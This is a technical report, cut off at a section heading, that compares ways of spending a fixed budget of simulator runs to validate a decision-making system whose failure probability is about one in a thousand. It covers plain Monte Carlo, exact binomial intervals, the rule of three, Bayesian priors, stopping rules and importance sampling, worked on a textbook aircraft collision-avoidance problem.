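# Choosing a validation method under a fixed budget of simulator calls when failures occur about once in a thousand runs

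## What is being chosen, and what question does each of the five methods answer?

Simulation-based validation tests a decision-making system in a computer model of its surroundings before people rely on it. The system might steer a car, advise a pilot, trade securities or recommend a medical test. Engineers use simulation because testing an unproven system on real roads or in real airspace can be too dangerous, and because they can repeat a situation many times. But a detailed simulation of a vehicle, its sensors and the traffic around it takes computing time, so a project is usually limited to a fixed number of runs. If the system is reasonably good, it passes nearly all of them.

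The same simulator runs could be used for any of five methods: ordinary random simulation, importance sampling, adversarial search, robustness analysis and Pareto trade analysis. Only the first two can be ranked by speed, because they estimate the same number, while the other three answer other questions.

### The terms of the problem

The *system under test* receives observations and chooses actions using a rule called its *policy*. The simulator models everything else. Each run begins from some starting condition and exposes the system to *disturbances*, which are things the system does not control, such as a gust of wind, a sensor error, or another driver's sudden braking. A *simulator call* is one complete run, and the budget is N calls.

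The *nominal distribution* is the probability distribution that engineers expect starting conditions and disturbances to follow in real operation. It comes from recorded data, expert judgement or both, and it is an assumption, like any other part of the simulator. If it understates how often strong gusts occur, every probability calculated from it will be wrong.

A *failure* is a run that violates a stated requirement, and the *failure probability*, p, is the chance that a run drawn from the nominal distribution fails. Equivalently, p is the expected value of a variable that equals 1 if the run fails and 0 if it does not. This report considers p near 0.001, or one failure in a thousand runs. Whether that rate is alarming depends on what a run represents, which could be a forty-second encounter between two aircraft or a whole day's driving. A *failure mode* is a distinct group of circumstances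 that leads to failure. For example, a car may hit a pedestrian because a parked truck hid her, or because its brakes responded late on a wet road. A single value of p combines the failures from all modes and does not show how much each contributes.

Estimates of p vary from one batch of random runs to the next. The *standard error* measures the size of that variation, and the *relative standard error* is the standard error divided by the quantity being estimated. The relative standard error is more informative for rare failures, because an error of 0.001 hardly matters if p is 0.3 but is as large as p itself if p is 0.001.

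All this assumes that nobody can work out the answer from the system's design, as *white-box* methods try to do. Formal verification, the best-known white-box method, can prove that no disturbance in a model leads to failure, but such proofs become impractical for large systems. Stanford AI Lab's *Black-Box Safety Validation* describes the alternative as giving up formal guarantees in exchange for scale. The tester treats the system as a *black box*, feeds it disturbances and watches what happens. This is usually the only option for large neural networks. The number of runs matters so much because the tester can observe a black box's behaviour only one run at a time.

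### The textbook treatment and its aircraft problem

The textbook *Algorithms for Decision Making* (Kochenderfer, Wheeler and Wray, 2022) presents all five analyses in one chapter, *Policy Validation*. The chapter starts with evaluating a performance measure, such as the probability of collision. It then covers importance sampling for rare events, robustness to errors in the model, trade-offs between competing measures, and adversarial analysis.

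In that problem, an intruder aircraft approaches head-on at a constant horizontal closing speed. Each second, an automatic system on board the other aircraft chooses one of three options: no advisory, a command to climb at 5 m/s, or a command to descend at 5 m/s. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance*, the textbook authors' web page on the problem, defines the state by four quantities: the aircraft's altitude relative to the intruder (h), its vertical rate, the previous advisory, and the time left until the potential collision. A collision occurs if the intruder is within 50 m when the time left reaches zero. Changing the advisory carries one hundredth of the penalty for a collision, because frequent changes are a nuisance to pilots.

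An advisory changes the aircraft's vertical rate by at most 1 m/s each second. An aircraft in level flight therefore needs five seconds to reach the commanded rate and, if it then holds that rate, about 13 seconds in total to move 50 m from its old altitude. Every second the simulator also adds a random vertical acceleration of −2, 0 or 2 m/s², with probabilities 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, so the random acceleration can be twice as large as any the advisory commands. Kochenderfer and colleagues describe the set-up as a highly simplified version of a problem from earlier work on real collision-avoidance systems.

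Each run begins 40 seconds before the potential collision, with the relative altitude drawn uniformly from −200 to 200 m and the vertical rate from −10 to 10 m/s. The chapter's text swaps these ranges, giving ±10 m and ±200 m/s. However, its plot of the two quantities shows the ranges given here, and a vertical rate of 200 m/s would make little sense beside advisories of 5 m/s. Kochenderfer, Wheeler and Wray's errata for the book do not list the error.

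One simulator call thus consists of a random starting altitude, a random starting rate and some forty random accelerations. The probability of the resulting run, or *trajectory*, is the probability of its starting state multiplied by the probability of each step that follows:

P(τ) = b(s₁) × ∏ₜ T(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

Here τ is the trajectory, b is the distribution of starting states, and T is the probability of moving to the next state given the present state s and the action a. This product is the nominal distribution for a system that acts over time. Importance sampling requires it to correct for runs that the method has made artificially common, and the goal of a search for the most likely failure is to maximize it.

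The chapter compares two policies. One comes from dynamic programming, which works backwards from the moment of potential collision to find the best advisory for every state on a grid. The other is a rule of thumb that applies when the aircraft are within 50 m of each other in altitude and less than 30 seconds from potential collision. Under this rule, an aircraft climbs if it is above the intruder and descends otherwise. The rule does not use the vertical rate, so it can produce a climb advisory for an aircraft that is slightly above the intruder but sinking fast, when descending would be easier.

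Because the problem is so small, dynamic programming can also compute the collision probability from every starting state on the grid without any random runs. This makes it a good teaching case, since sampling methods can be checked against these probabilities, a reference nobody has for a full aircraft simulation.

### Three tasks in the research literature

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2021) divides the field a little differently. It reviews methods for systems in which software and physical machinery interact, such as cars, aircraft and robots, and distinguishes three tasks. *Falsification* looks for any disturbance that makes the system fail. *Most-likely-failure analysis* looks for the failing disturbance with the highest probability, or the highest density where disturbances vary continuously. The third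 task is to estimate the failure probability. The last two tasks require a nominal distribution, while falsification needs only a definition of failure and the freedom to set disturbances.

The definition of failure needs more care than it usually gets, because the same policy in the same simulator can have different values of p under different definitions, and more computing won't remove the difference. As an example of a formal requirement, Corso and colleagues give a rule that two aircraft must never be within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same moment. If the aircraft in the textbook problem passes 40 m (about 131 feet) above the intruder, the textbook counts this as a collision, but it doesn't violate the survey's rule.

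The survey's tasks cover three of the textbook's five analyses. Random simulation and importance sampling both estimate the failure probability, while adversarial search serves the survey's first two tasks. The other two analyses, robustness analysis and trade analysis, are not among the three because they repeat estimates under altered assumptions and for altered designs, respectively. These repeated estimates must share the budget, so dividing 10,000 calls equally among ten designs leaves 1,000 for each.

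*Algorithms for Validation*, a forthcoming textbook by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, covers the subject more fully, from falsification and estimating failure probabilities to formal methods and monitoring systems in operation. The bookseller Schweitzer lists MIT Press's publication date as about 10 November 2026. In *The Evolution of Safety*, a Stanford HAI interview, Kochenderfer mentions that the group has already released a preprint.

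### Five kinds of answer

The differences are easiest to see in what each method needs and what it returns.

| Method | Source of the runs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal simulation | Independent draws from the nominal distribution | An estimate of p |
| Importance sampling | Draws from a distribution in which failures are more common, each with a correcting weight | An estimate of the same p, from fewer calls if the distribution suits the problem |
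| Adversarial search | Disturbances that an algorithm picks in order to cause a failure | A failing run, ideally a likely one |
| Robustness analysis | Repeated tests with altered assumptions in the simulator | The change in p |
| Pareto trade analysis | Tests of several designs on two or more measures | The designs that no other design dominates |

*Nominal simulation* is also called direct or plain Monte Carlo. In importance sampling, the altered distribution is called the *proposal distribution*, and the *importance weight* of a run is its probability under the nominal distribution divided by its probability under the proposal. A run that is a hundred times more likely under the proposal than under the nominal distribution therefore has a weight of one hundredth. In trade analysis, one design dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. The designs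 that no other design dominates form the *Pareto frontier*.

We can compare the five methods on a small example. A system is subject to a single disturbance X, which could be the strength of a gust in standard deviations above the average. X follows the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the system fails whenever X exceeds 3.09. The area under the curve beyond 3.09 is 0.001, so the failure probability p is 0.001. Each simulator call takes a value of X and returns whether the system fails.

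Nominal simulation draws N values from the bell curve, counts those above 3.09 and divides by N. Importance sampling draws from a curve with more of its mass near 3.09, then weights each failing value to correct for the oversampling. An adversarial search increases X until the system fails and might return X = 3.6. A search for the *most likely failure* would return a value just above 3.09, where the bell curve is highest within the failing region. Robustness analysis estimates how p would change if gusts were stronger or more variable than the standard normal curve implies. A trade analysis treats the limit of 3.09 as a property of the design that engineers could raise by adding weight or cost.

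If the system instead fails only when X exceeds 6, the failure probability drops to about one in a billion, a million times smaller than before. A falsification search that is free to choose any X will still find a failing run, perhaps after a few more calls, so finding a failure does not distinguish the two systems. Corso and colleagues describe two grounds on which people consider a system safe: testers have adequately explored the possible disturbances and found no failure, or the failure probability is below an acceptable threshold. The second system does not meet the first standard because the search finds a failure, but its failure probability would be below almost any threshold.

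A failure probability can leave out just as much information. Suppose a third system fails when X is above 3.29 or below −3.29. Its failure probability is also 0.001, so even a perfect estimate of p could not distinguish it from the original system. But it has two failure modes instead of one, and a repair that deals with upward gusts would remove only half of its failures. An exact value of p under the nominal distribution also doesn't show how much p would change if that distribution were wrong.

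Which of these methods is best depends on what the result is for. An authority that will approve a system only if p is below 0.002 needs an estimate of p, and a failing run alone doesn't show whether p is below that limit. An engineer with a week left for repairs needs failing runs to study and can do without a precise probability. Nominal simulation can also supply those runs, in proportion to how often each kind of failure really occurs, but it produces them slowly when p is small. A manager choosing between a cautious design with many false alarms and a bolder one with few needs measures of both false alarms and collisions for each design. Even the complete Pareto frontier doesn't determine that choice, because it doesn't specify how many extra false alarms are worth accepting to prevent one collision.

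The small example is much simpler than the aircraft problem. It has one disturbance per run instead of about forty, which makes adversarial search look far easier than it is, and it has a single failure mode, so importance sampling only has to cover one failure region. But its exact answer is known, so we can check every method against it. Budgets of 1,000 and 10,000 calls are enough to show most of the differences between the methods. Under nominal simulation, these budgets yield an average of one and ten failures, respectively.

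## What can ordinary random simulation tell at a failure probability of 0.001?

In nominal simulation, each run fails independently with the same unknown probability p. If k of N runs fail, the estimate of p is k/N.

### How the error shrinks as runs accumulate

Let X equal 1 if a run fails and 0 otherwise. Its mean is p. Since X² is the same as X, the mean of X² is also p, so the variance of a single run is p − p², or p(1 − p). Averaging N independent runs divides the variance by N:

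Var(k/N) = p(1 − p)/N

Relative standard error = √[(1 − p)/(Np)]

When p is small, 1 − p is almost 1 and the relative standard error is close to 1/√(Np), so precision depends almost entirely on Np, the expected number of failures. A relative standard error of 10% requires about 100 expected failures, which means 100,000 runs if p is 0.001 and 100 million if p is one in a million. López (2026), in *Sequential Monte Carlo for Network Resilience Assessment and Control*, gives the same formula and places the serious difficulty at probabilities of about one in a million or less. By that standard 0.001 is a mild case, though it still requires many runs.

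| Runs (N) | Expected failures | Chance of seeing none | Relative standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 90% | 316% |
| 300 | 0.3 | 74% | 182% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 37% | 100% |
| 3,000 | 3 | 5% | 58% |
| 10,000 | 10 | under 0.01% | 32% |
| 100,000 | 100 | practically nil | 10% |

With 1,000 calls, the estimated failure probability can only be a multiple of 0.001. It is 0 in 37% of batches, exactly right in another 37%, and at least twice the true value in 26%. With 10,000 calls, about 96% of batches contain between 4 and 16 failures, so the estimate usually lies between 0.0004 and 0.0016. This precision is enough to distinguish a system that fails once in a thousand runs from one that fails once in a hundred, but not from one that fails once in 1,500.

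Very small batches can give estimates that are too high or too low. Rubino and Tuffin (2009) point out in their tutorial, *An Introduction to Monte Carlo Methods and Rare Event Simulation*, that if a failure occurs when N is far below 1/p, the estimate is too high. One failure in 100 runs gives 0.01, ten times the true value. About 90% of batches of that size contain no failures and give an estimate of zero. Rubino and Tuffin also note that halving the width of an interval takes four times as many runs, because the width shrinks with the square root of N.

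### Three collisions in 10,000 runs

The textbook chapter *Policy Validation* reports 10,000 runs of the aircraft problem using the policy from dynamic programming. Three ended in collisions, which gives an estimated failure probability of 0.0003. The standard deviation of the individual results was 0.0173. Dividing by √10,000 gives a standard error of 0.000173 and a relative standard error of 0.578, which is about 1/√3, where 3 is the number of collisions. In the chapter's plot of the estimate against the number of runs, the curve jumps at each collision and then falls gradually over the runs without one.

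The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate. Here that gives −0.0000394 to 0.000639, but a probability cannot be negative. The problem that makes the lower end negative also affects the upper end, so cutting the interval off at zero would not fix it.

The approximation assumes that the failure count follows a symmetric bell curve, but when only a handful of failures are expected, the count is bunched near zero with a long tail to the right. The standard error also comes from the same few failures as the estimate, so a batch that happens to contain too few gives an estimate that is too low and an interval that is too narrow. If there are no failures, the interval shrinks to the single point zero.

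Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated how often the standard interval contains the true value, p. When p is 0.005, the nominal 95% interval contains it 94.5% of the time at 591 runs but only 79.2% of the time at 592. The drop occurs because the interval for a batch with one failure just reaches 0.005 at 591 runs and falls just short at 592, and about 15% of batches have exactly one failure.

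The same calculation for p = 0.001 shows that the standard interval contains p only 63% of the time at 1,000 calls, mainly because the interval misses p whenever a batch has no failures. At 10,000 calls, it contains p about 93% of the time, but most of the intervals that miss are wholly below p, which makes the system look safer than it is.

The exact interval, named after Clopper and Pearson, contains the values of p that fit the count and doesn't rely on the bell curve. For three collisions in 10,000 runs, its lower end is the value of p at which three or more collisions would have a probability of 2.5%, and its upper end is the value at which three or fewer would. Statistical software computes both ends as quantiles of beta distributions. The interval runs from about 0.00006 to 0.00088, so the data are compatible with values of p from a fifth of the estimate to almost three times it.

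| 95% interval for three collisions in 10,000 runs | Lower end | Upper end |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | −0.00004 | 0.00064 |
| Exact (Clopper–Pearson) | 0.00006 | 0.00088 |
| Wilson | 0.00010 | 0.00088 |
| Jeffreys | 0.00008 | 0.00080 |

The exact interval contains the true value at least 95% of the time, whatever p is. At p = 0.001 it does so about 98% of the time at both 1,000 and 10,000 calls. Brown and colleagues consider the extra coverage wasteful and prefer shorter intervals such as Wilson's, which uses a better version of the normal approximation, and Jeffreys', which is Bayesian. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) gives formulas for the extra length and the extra runs that exactness requires. But Brown and colleagues make an exception for users who insist that coverage never drop below the stated level, and a safety claim is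 a good reason to insist. Brown and colleagues also calculate that the coverage of Wilson's interval falls to about 84% when the expected number of failures is near 0.18. For the three collisions, the choice among the exact, Wilson and Jeffreys intervals makes little difference to the upper end, but the ordinary normal approximation understates it by about a quarter.

### When no run fails

Zero failures is the most likely result of a small test, or close to it, and the exact upper bound on the failure probability is then simple to calculate. If the failure probability is p, the chance that N runs all pass is (1 − p)^N. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance is 5%. Solving (1 − p)^N = 0.05 gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/N ≈ 2.996/N, which is very nearly 3/N. This is the *rule of three*, which Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not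 yet occurred*, recommended to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication, for series of more than 30 patients.

No failure in 1,000 runs therefore gives an upper bound of about 0.003. To bring the bound below 0.001, the tester needs about 3,000 clean runs, and a system whose p really is 0.001 produces such a record only 5% of the time. One failure along the way raises the requirement to about 4,750 runs, and two raise it to about 6,300. (These are one-sided bounds. The upper end of the two-sided exact interval for 1,000 clean runs is a little higher, at 0.0037, because it leaves 2.5% rather than 5% beyond it.)

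Suppose an authority will approve a system only if it has 95% confidence that p is below 0.002. This requires at least about 1,500 runs with no failures, so a budget of 1,000 calls is too small. With 10,000 calls, the system qualifies if it fails no more than 12 times. A system with p = 0.001, half the limit, would qualify in only about 79% of such tests.

People sometimes use the bound as if it were an estimate. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* objects to this because decision makers may compare a bound for one option with an estimate for another, and because the pessimism compounds when they combine several bounds. Suppose that in 1,000 runs each, design A has no failures and design B has two. Comparing A's bound of 0.003 with B's estimate of 0.002 makes A look worse, although A failed less often.

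### Adding what was known before the test

The Bayesian alternative describes what we know about p with a probability distribution and updates it as runs come in. The usual starting point, or *prior*, is a beta distribution with parameters a and b. Its mean is a/(a + b), and it acts roughly like earlier experience of a failures in a + b runs. After k failures in N new runs, the updated distribution, or *posterior*, is also a beta distribution, with parameters a + k and b + N − k.

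The choice among reasonable priors makes little difference to the estimate of p after ten failures, but strongly affects it when there are none, as the table below shows. Each cell gives the posterior mean, followed by the value below which p lies with 95% probability.

| Prior | No failures in 1,000 runs | Ten failures in 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1), uniform | 0.0010; 0.0030 | 0.0011; 0.0017 |
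| Beta(0.5, 0.5), Jeffreys | 0.0005; 0.0019 | 0.0010; 0.0016 |
| Beta(1, 999) | 0.0005; 0.0015 | 0.0010; 0.0015 |
| Beta(10, 9,990) | 0.0009; 0.0014 | 0.0010; 0.0014 |

After 1,000 runs without a failure, the first two priors give posterior means that differ by a factor of two, even though statisticians regard both priors as *noninformative*, meaning that they are supposed to have little influence on the result. The uniform prior gives almost exactly the same upper bound as the rule of three.

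Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, argue that when no failures have been observed, testers should replace noninformative priors with ones that state what they believe. Both common noninformative priors put half their probability on failure rates above 0.5, which is unreasonable for any system worth testing. Their example is a new contrast agent for radiology that caused no serious reaction in 167 patients. The old agent caused one in about 0.15% of patients. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8%, twelve times the old risk. Winkler and colleagues instead chose a prior with a mean of 0.15% and a 95% chance that the risk was below 0.75%. A beta distribution with a = 0.042 and b = 27.96 fits these values, and after updating on the 167 patients, its 95th percentile is 0.11%.

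That is a sixteenfold drop, even though the prior seems to carry the weight of only 28 patients. It happens because a is so small that the prior is concentrated near zero. The prior gives even odds that the risk is below about 1.4 in a billion, which I doubt anyone would guess from its two stated features.

Anyone who would not accept those odds should also reject the 0.11% figure. The argument for using an honest prior is sound, but when the data contain no failures, a few summary figures are not enough to determine one, and a developer who wants approval has a motive to choose a favourable one. An authority can therefore reasonably ask for the result under several priors.

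Winkler and colleagues also argue that, whatever one thinks of priors, choosing a cautiously high value of p can lead to a decision that takes too much risk. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Setting the false-positive rate at the rule-of-three bound, 3/13,000, gives her a 1.8% chance of having the disorder. With a Beta(1, 999) prior, the posterior mean rate is 1/14,000 and her chance is 5.3%, about three times as high.

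### What the same runs show besides p

A batch of nominal runs estimates the rates of common events much more efficiently than the failure rate. In the aircraft problem, the estimated rate of advisories settled far sooner than the collision estimate because advisories are common. If three runs in ten produce an advisory, about 230 runs bring the relative standard error down to 10%, compared with 100,000 for a failure probability of 0.001. A tester can therefore measure false alarms, delays or fuel use well on a budget too small to estimate the collision rate precisely.

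The runs also give the whole distribution of an outcome. The textbook plots the distance by which the aircraft missed each other in 10,000 runs. Five per cent of those is 500 runs, so the fifth percentile of miss distance is easy to estimate. If a design's near misses are getting closer, that percentile may show it before the collision count does. Estimating a collision probability from near misses requires an additional assumption about the shape of the tail.

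Each failure mode occurs in nominal runs at its real rate, so these runs can reveal modes that the tester didn't know existed. This is the strongest reason to use some calls on nominal runs even when other methods are available. However, a mode that causes a tenth of all failures has a probability of 0.0001 per run, so 10,000 calls have a 37% chance of missing it. With 1,000 calls, there is a 61% chance of missing even a mode that causes half of all failures.

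Nominal simulation also needs only a way to draw disturbances, which could be as crude as replaying randomly chosen recordings. The tester doesn't need to know where failures lie or have a formula for the disturbances' density, whereas importance sampling needs the density ratio. The number of disturbances per run doesn't affect how quickly the error falls as runs are added. Rubino and Tuffin contrast this with the trapezoidal rule, a standard method of numerical integration, whose error falls as N^(−2/d) in d dimensions. In forty dimensions, halving that error would take about a million times as many runs, whereas random simulation needs four times as many in any number of dimensions.

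Finally, the tester can reuse stored runs. If the authority replaces the textbook's 50 m collision rule with a different separation rule, the tester can rescore the recorded trajectories without new simulator calls. If the nominal distribution changes, reweighting can sometimes adapt the runs to it. These methods don't carry over to a changed policy, because the stored runs show what the old policy did.

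### When to stop

Engineers who launch 10,000 runs usually watch the results as they come in, and using those results to decide when to stop can distort the estimate. *Stopping rules for Monte Carlo methods* (Wu and Kawai, 2025) reviews rules that set the number of runs from the data, and distinguishes targets for absolute error from targets for relative error.

A naive absolute rule, such as stopping once the estimated standard error drops below 0.0005, fails badly for rare events. If no run has failed, the estimated standard error is zero, so the tester stops almost immediately with an estimate of zero for p. Wu and Kawai warn that relative rules can stop too early if the sample mean happens to be large compared with the sample variance. For example, if the first run fails, the estimate is 1 and the estimated variance is zero.

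If testing stops at the first failure, on run N, estimating the failure probability p as 1/N gives too high a value on average. When p is 0.001, the average wait for a failure is 1,000 runs, which is also the baseline an adversarial search has to beat. But the average of 1/N is −p ln(p)/(1 − p), or about 0.0069, nearly seven times the true value. Early failures cause this bias, because about one batch in ten fails within the first 105 runs and gives an estimate near 0.01 or above.

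The rule of three still holds if the tester watches the results and stops at any moment before the first failure. The reported bound, 3/N, is too low only if the clean record is longer than 3/p runs, and the chance of that is 5%. Decision Science News simulated testers who stopped halfway to the first defect, with true probabilities of 0.001 to 0.003, and almost all of the bounds were above the true value. Restarting the count after a failure breaks the rule. A system with p = 0.001 needs about 19,000 runs on average to produce 3,000 clean ones in a row, so a tester who ignores the failures and keeps running will always get the certificate eventually. A repair justifies a new count if it changed the system.

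In *inverse binomial sampling*, the tester fixes a number of failures r in advance and runs the simulator until the r-th failure occurs, on run N. *Estimation of a probability with optimum guaranteed confidence in inverse binomial sampling* (Mendo and Hernando, 2010) traces the scheme to Haldane in 1945. The unbiased estimate of the failure probability p is (r − 1)/(N − 1). The last run is a failure by design, so it carries no information about p, and the formula leaves it out of both counts. Dividing r by N instead would overstate p by about 11% on average when r is 10.

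If testing stops at the r-th failure, with r at least 3, the mean squared error relative to p² is below 1/(r − 2) for any p. Stopping at ten failures therefore keeps the root-mean-square relative error below about 35%, and takes an average of r/p = 10,000 runs here. A fixed 10,000 runs gives a similar error of 32%, so stopping at a failure count saves no runs on average. Its advantage is that the tester knows the precision before knowing p, and a safer system automatically gets a longer test.

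Mendo and Hernando also found the best guarantee any such scheme can offer, which for ten failures is an estimate within a factor of 1.88 of p with 95% confidence. If the tenth failure came on run 10,000, their method would give a range of about 0.0005 to 0.0018. For tighter guarantees, *Probability Estimation with Truncated Inverse Binomial Sampling* (2019) gives a sufficient number of failures for any relative margin. For a 10% margin at 95% confidence, that number is 839, which would take about 839,000 runs at p = 0.001. The bell-curve approximation suggests that 384 failures would be enough, but doesn't guarantee it.

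Waiting for the r-th failure can exceed a fixed budget, because the number of runs needed has no upper limit. With 10,000 calls and p = 0.001, there is a 46% chance that the budget runs out before the tenth failure. A target of five failures is safer, since the tester reaches it within the budget 97% of the time and after 5,000 runs on average, but the guaranteed bound on the relative error rises to 58%.

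## When does importance sampling need fewer calls?

Nominal simulation is imprecise at a failure probability of 0.001 because it produces so few failures. Importance sampling draws runs from a proposal distribution that produces more failures in the same number of calls, then weights the results. With a well-chosen proposal, 100 calls can match the precision of about 29,000 nominal runs, but a badly chosen one can give an estimate of half the true value with a reported error of 2%, even after 10,000 calls.

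Finding a good proposal costs calls too, but the method is easiest to understand with a proposal already in hand.

### The weighted estimator

As before, P(τ) is the nominal probability of a run τ. Let Q(τ) be its probability under the proposal, and let F(τ) equal 1 if the run fails and 0 otherwise. The failure probability p is the sum of P(τ) over all failing runs, and multiplying and dividing each term by Q(τ) doesn't change the sum:

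p = Σ F(τ) P(τ) = Σ F(τ) w(τ) Q(τ), where w(τ) = P(τ)/Q(τ)

The last sum is the average of F(τ)w(τ) over runs drawn from Q. The tester therefore draws N runs from Q, adds up the importance weights of those that fail, and divides by N:

p̂ = (1/N) Σ F(τᵢ) w(τᵢ)

The expected value of p̂ is exactly p for any N, provided that Q gives some probability to every failing run that can occur under P, which is the condition Biondini (2015) states in *An Introduction to Rare Event Simulation and Importance Sampling*. *Policy Validation* requires Q to cover every possible run, but passing runs add nothing to the sum, so covering the failing runs is enough to estimate p. If Q leaves out some failures, the estimate converges to p minus their probability, and nothing in the output shows the shortfall.

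For a system that acts over time, the weight is a product of ratios, one for the starting state and one for each step. If the proposal changes only the starting state, the other ratios all equal 1.

The variance follows from the same trick. Because w²Q = wP, the mean of Fw² under the proposal equals the mean of Fw under the nominal distribution, which is p times w̄, the average weight of the failures that occur in real operation. This gives

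Var(p̂) = (p w̄ − p²)/N

Relative variance per call = w̄/p − 1

Under nominal simulation all weights are 1, so the relative variance is 1/p − 1, or 999. Importance sampling has a lower variance whenever w̄ is below 1. The average w̄ counts each kind of failure in proportion to how often it occurs under P, not under the proposal Q. A kind of failure that is rarer under Q than under P has weights above 1, and it can dominate w̄ even if no run in the batch fails that way.

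The variance would be zero if Q(τ) = F(τ)P(τ)/p, which is the nominal distribution restricted to failures. Every run would then fail with a weight of exactly p, so a single call would give p. Nobody can use this proposal, because computing its weights requires already knowing p. A tester could draw from it without knowing p by running nominal simulations and keeping only the failures, but each draw would take about 1,000 calls. A practical proposal should approximate it by producing failures in roughly the proportions in which they really occur.

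### A single failure region

In the small example, the system fails when a standard normal disturbance X exceeds 3.09. Suppose the proposal is the same bell curve with its mean moved from 0 to 3.09. Half of the runs now fail, and a run with disturbance x has the weight exp(−3.09x + 3.09²/2). This weight is 0.0084 for a failure just above the limit and 0.0004 for a failure at 4.09.

The relative variance per call falls from 999 to about 3.5. A hundred calls therefore give a relative standard error of 19%, and matching that with nominal runs would take about 29,000 of them. For a shift of m, the relative variance is exp(m²) × Pr(X > 3.09 + m)/p² − 1, where X is again standard normal.

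| Mean of the proposal | Share of runs that fail | Relative variance per call | Relative standard error at 1,000 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (nominal) | 0.1% | 999 | 100% |
| 1 | 1.8% | 57 | 24% |
| 2 | 14% | 8.8 | 9% |
| 3.09 | 50% | 3.5 | 6% |
| 5 | 97% | 20 | 14% |
| 7 | over 99.9% | 5,800 | 241% |

The best shift is about 3.25, but it hardly improves on 3.09. Even a shift of 1, at which only one run in 55 fails, cuts the number of calls needed by a factor of about 17. Shifting too far is more dangerous than shifting too little. With the mean at 7, almost every run fails, but the estimate is worse than under nominal simulation. Most failures under the nominal distribution lie just above 3.09, where this proposal almost never produces samples, and the few it does produce there have weights of up to 18. The share of runs that fail is therefore a poor measure of a proposal's quality.

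A proposal that is too narrow can also make the variance infinite. This happens if the curve centred on 3.09 has a standard deviation of 0.7 instead of 1, because its tail is then so thin that the weights of extreme failures grow without limit. In *Efficient Simulation Techniques for Stochastic Model Checking*, Reijsbergen (2013) gives the same warning about unsuitable proposals in general.

A proposal that improves the estimate of one quantity can make the estimate of another much less accurate. Hesterberg (1995), in *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions*, works through the normal example at p = 0.01. Moving the proposal's mean to the failure limit cuts the variance of the estimated failure probability by a factor of 37, but it multiplies the variance of the estimated mean of X by 1,433. At p = 0.001, the variance of the estimated mean grows by a factor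 of about 148,000. A proposal aimed at failures therefore loses most of the information about common events that nominal runs provide with few calls.

### The textbook's aircraft experiment

*Policy Validation* tests importance sampling on a harder version of the aircraft problem, in which runs begin 20 seconds before the potential collision instead of 40. The proposal distribution samples dangerous combinations of starting altitude and vertical rate more often, but does not change the random accelerations. Nominal simulation produced 246 collisions in 50,000 runs, which puts the collision probability at about 0.005. Importance sampling produced 939 collisions in the same number of runs. The two probability estimates agreed after all 50,000 runs, and the importance-sampling estimate was already close to its final value after 10,000.

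The proposal came from the grid of collision probabilities that dynamic programming can compute for this problem. Averaging those probabilities over the nominal starting states gives p directly, so sampling was unnecessary here. Sampling makes more sense if the tester computes the grid from a crude model and then samples in the detailed simulator. The weights keep the estimate unbiased even where the crude model is wrong, as long as that model never assigns zero risk to a start from which a collision is possible.

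The saving was also modest. Even if all 939 collisions had had equal weights, the method could have cut the number of calls by a factor of only about four. The textbook example drew starting states in proportion to their collision probabilities. A run from a state with collision probability c then has weight p/c, where p is the overall collision probability, so a collision from a nearly safe start is very rare but has a very large weight. If the grid's probabilities match the simulator's, the relative variance per call is A/p − 1, where A is the share of nominal starts from which a collision is possible. The whole saving therefore comes from skipping starts from which a collision is impossible. Drawing in proportion to the square root of c would minimize the variance.

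### When the proposal misses a failure mode

The earlier system has two equally likely failure modes, X above 3.29 and X below −3.29. A tester who knows only about the upper failures moves the mean of the proposal to 3.29. About half the runs fail, the weights look reasonable, and after 1,000 calls the estimate is near 0.0005, half the true failure probability, with a reported relative standard error of 6%. After 10,000 calls the reported error has fallen to 2%, but the estimate has barely changed.

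The estimator is still unbiased. About one call in 42 billion lands below −3.29, and its weight is more than 11 million, so one such run in a batch of 1,000 calls would push the estimated probability above 11,000. Averaged over a vast number of batches, these overestimates exactly make up for the missing half. The true relative variance per call is about 25 billion, but the tester calculates 3.7 because the sample doesn't include the runs that account for the rest.

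Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021) prove a general version of this in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*. Their system fails above γ or below −kγ, with k between 0 and 3, and the proposal is centred on γ. As γ grows, the true relative variance grows exponentially, but the error calculated from the sample stays small. The estimate approaches the probability of the upper failures alone. If k is less than 1, the proposal misses the more likely of the two failure regions.

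In a two-dimensional test with two main failure regions, a standard automatic method fitted a single bell curve, found only one region and underestimated the failure probability by about half, even though the relative error it reported was mostly below 5%. The same method did well when it was allowed to fit a mixture of two bell curves.

Centring the proposal on the most likely failure is standard advice from *large-deviations theory*, the study of how very rare events come about. *Counterexamples in importance sampling for large deviations probabilities* (Glasserman and Wang, 1997) gives examples where proposals built on that theory perform provably badly, with a variance that can fall more slowly than that of naive simulation. In response, *Efficient Importance Sampling for Monte Carlo Evaluation of Exceedance Probabilities* (Chan and Lai, 2007) replaces the single shifted distribution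 with a mixture of several. According to Arief and colleagues, such a mixture needs a component at every *dominating point* to work. A dominating point is roughly the most likely failure within its own part of the failure region. For a black box, though, the full set of these points is unknown.

A missed mode can greatly increase the variance while barely affecting the estimate. Suppose the system fails above 3.09 or below −4.5. The lower mode accounts for only 0.3% of failures, but with the proposal centred on 3.09 it raises the relative variance per call from 3.5 to about a billion. In any batch that a tester could run, missing that mode will only make the estimate 0.3% too low. The practical harm depends on the share of the failure probability that lies where samples from the proposal almost never fall.

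### Mixing in other distributions

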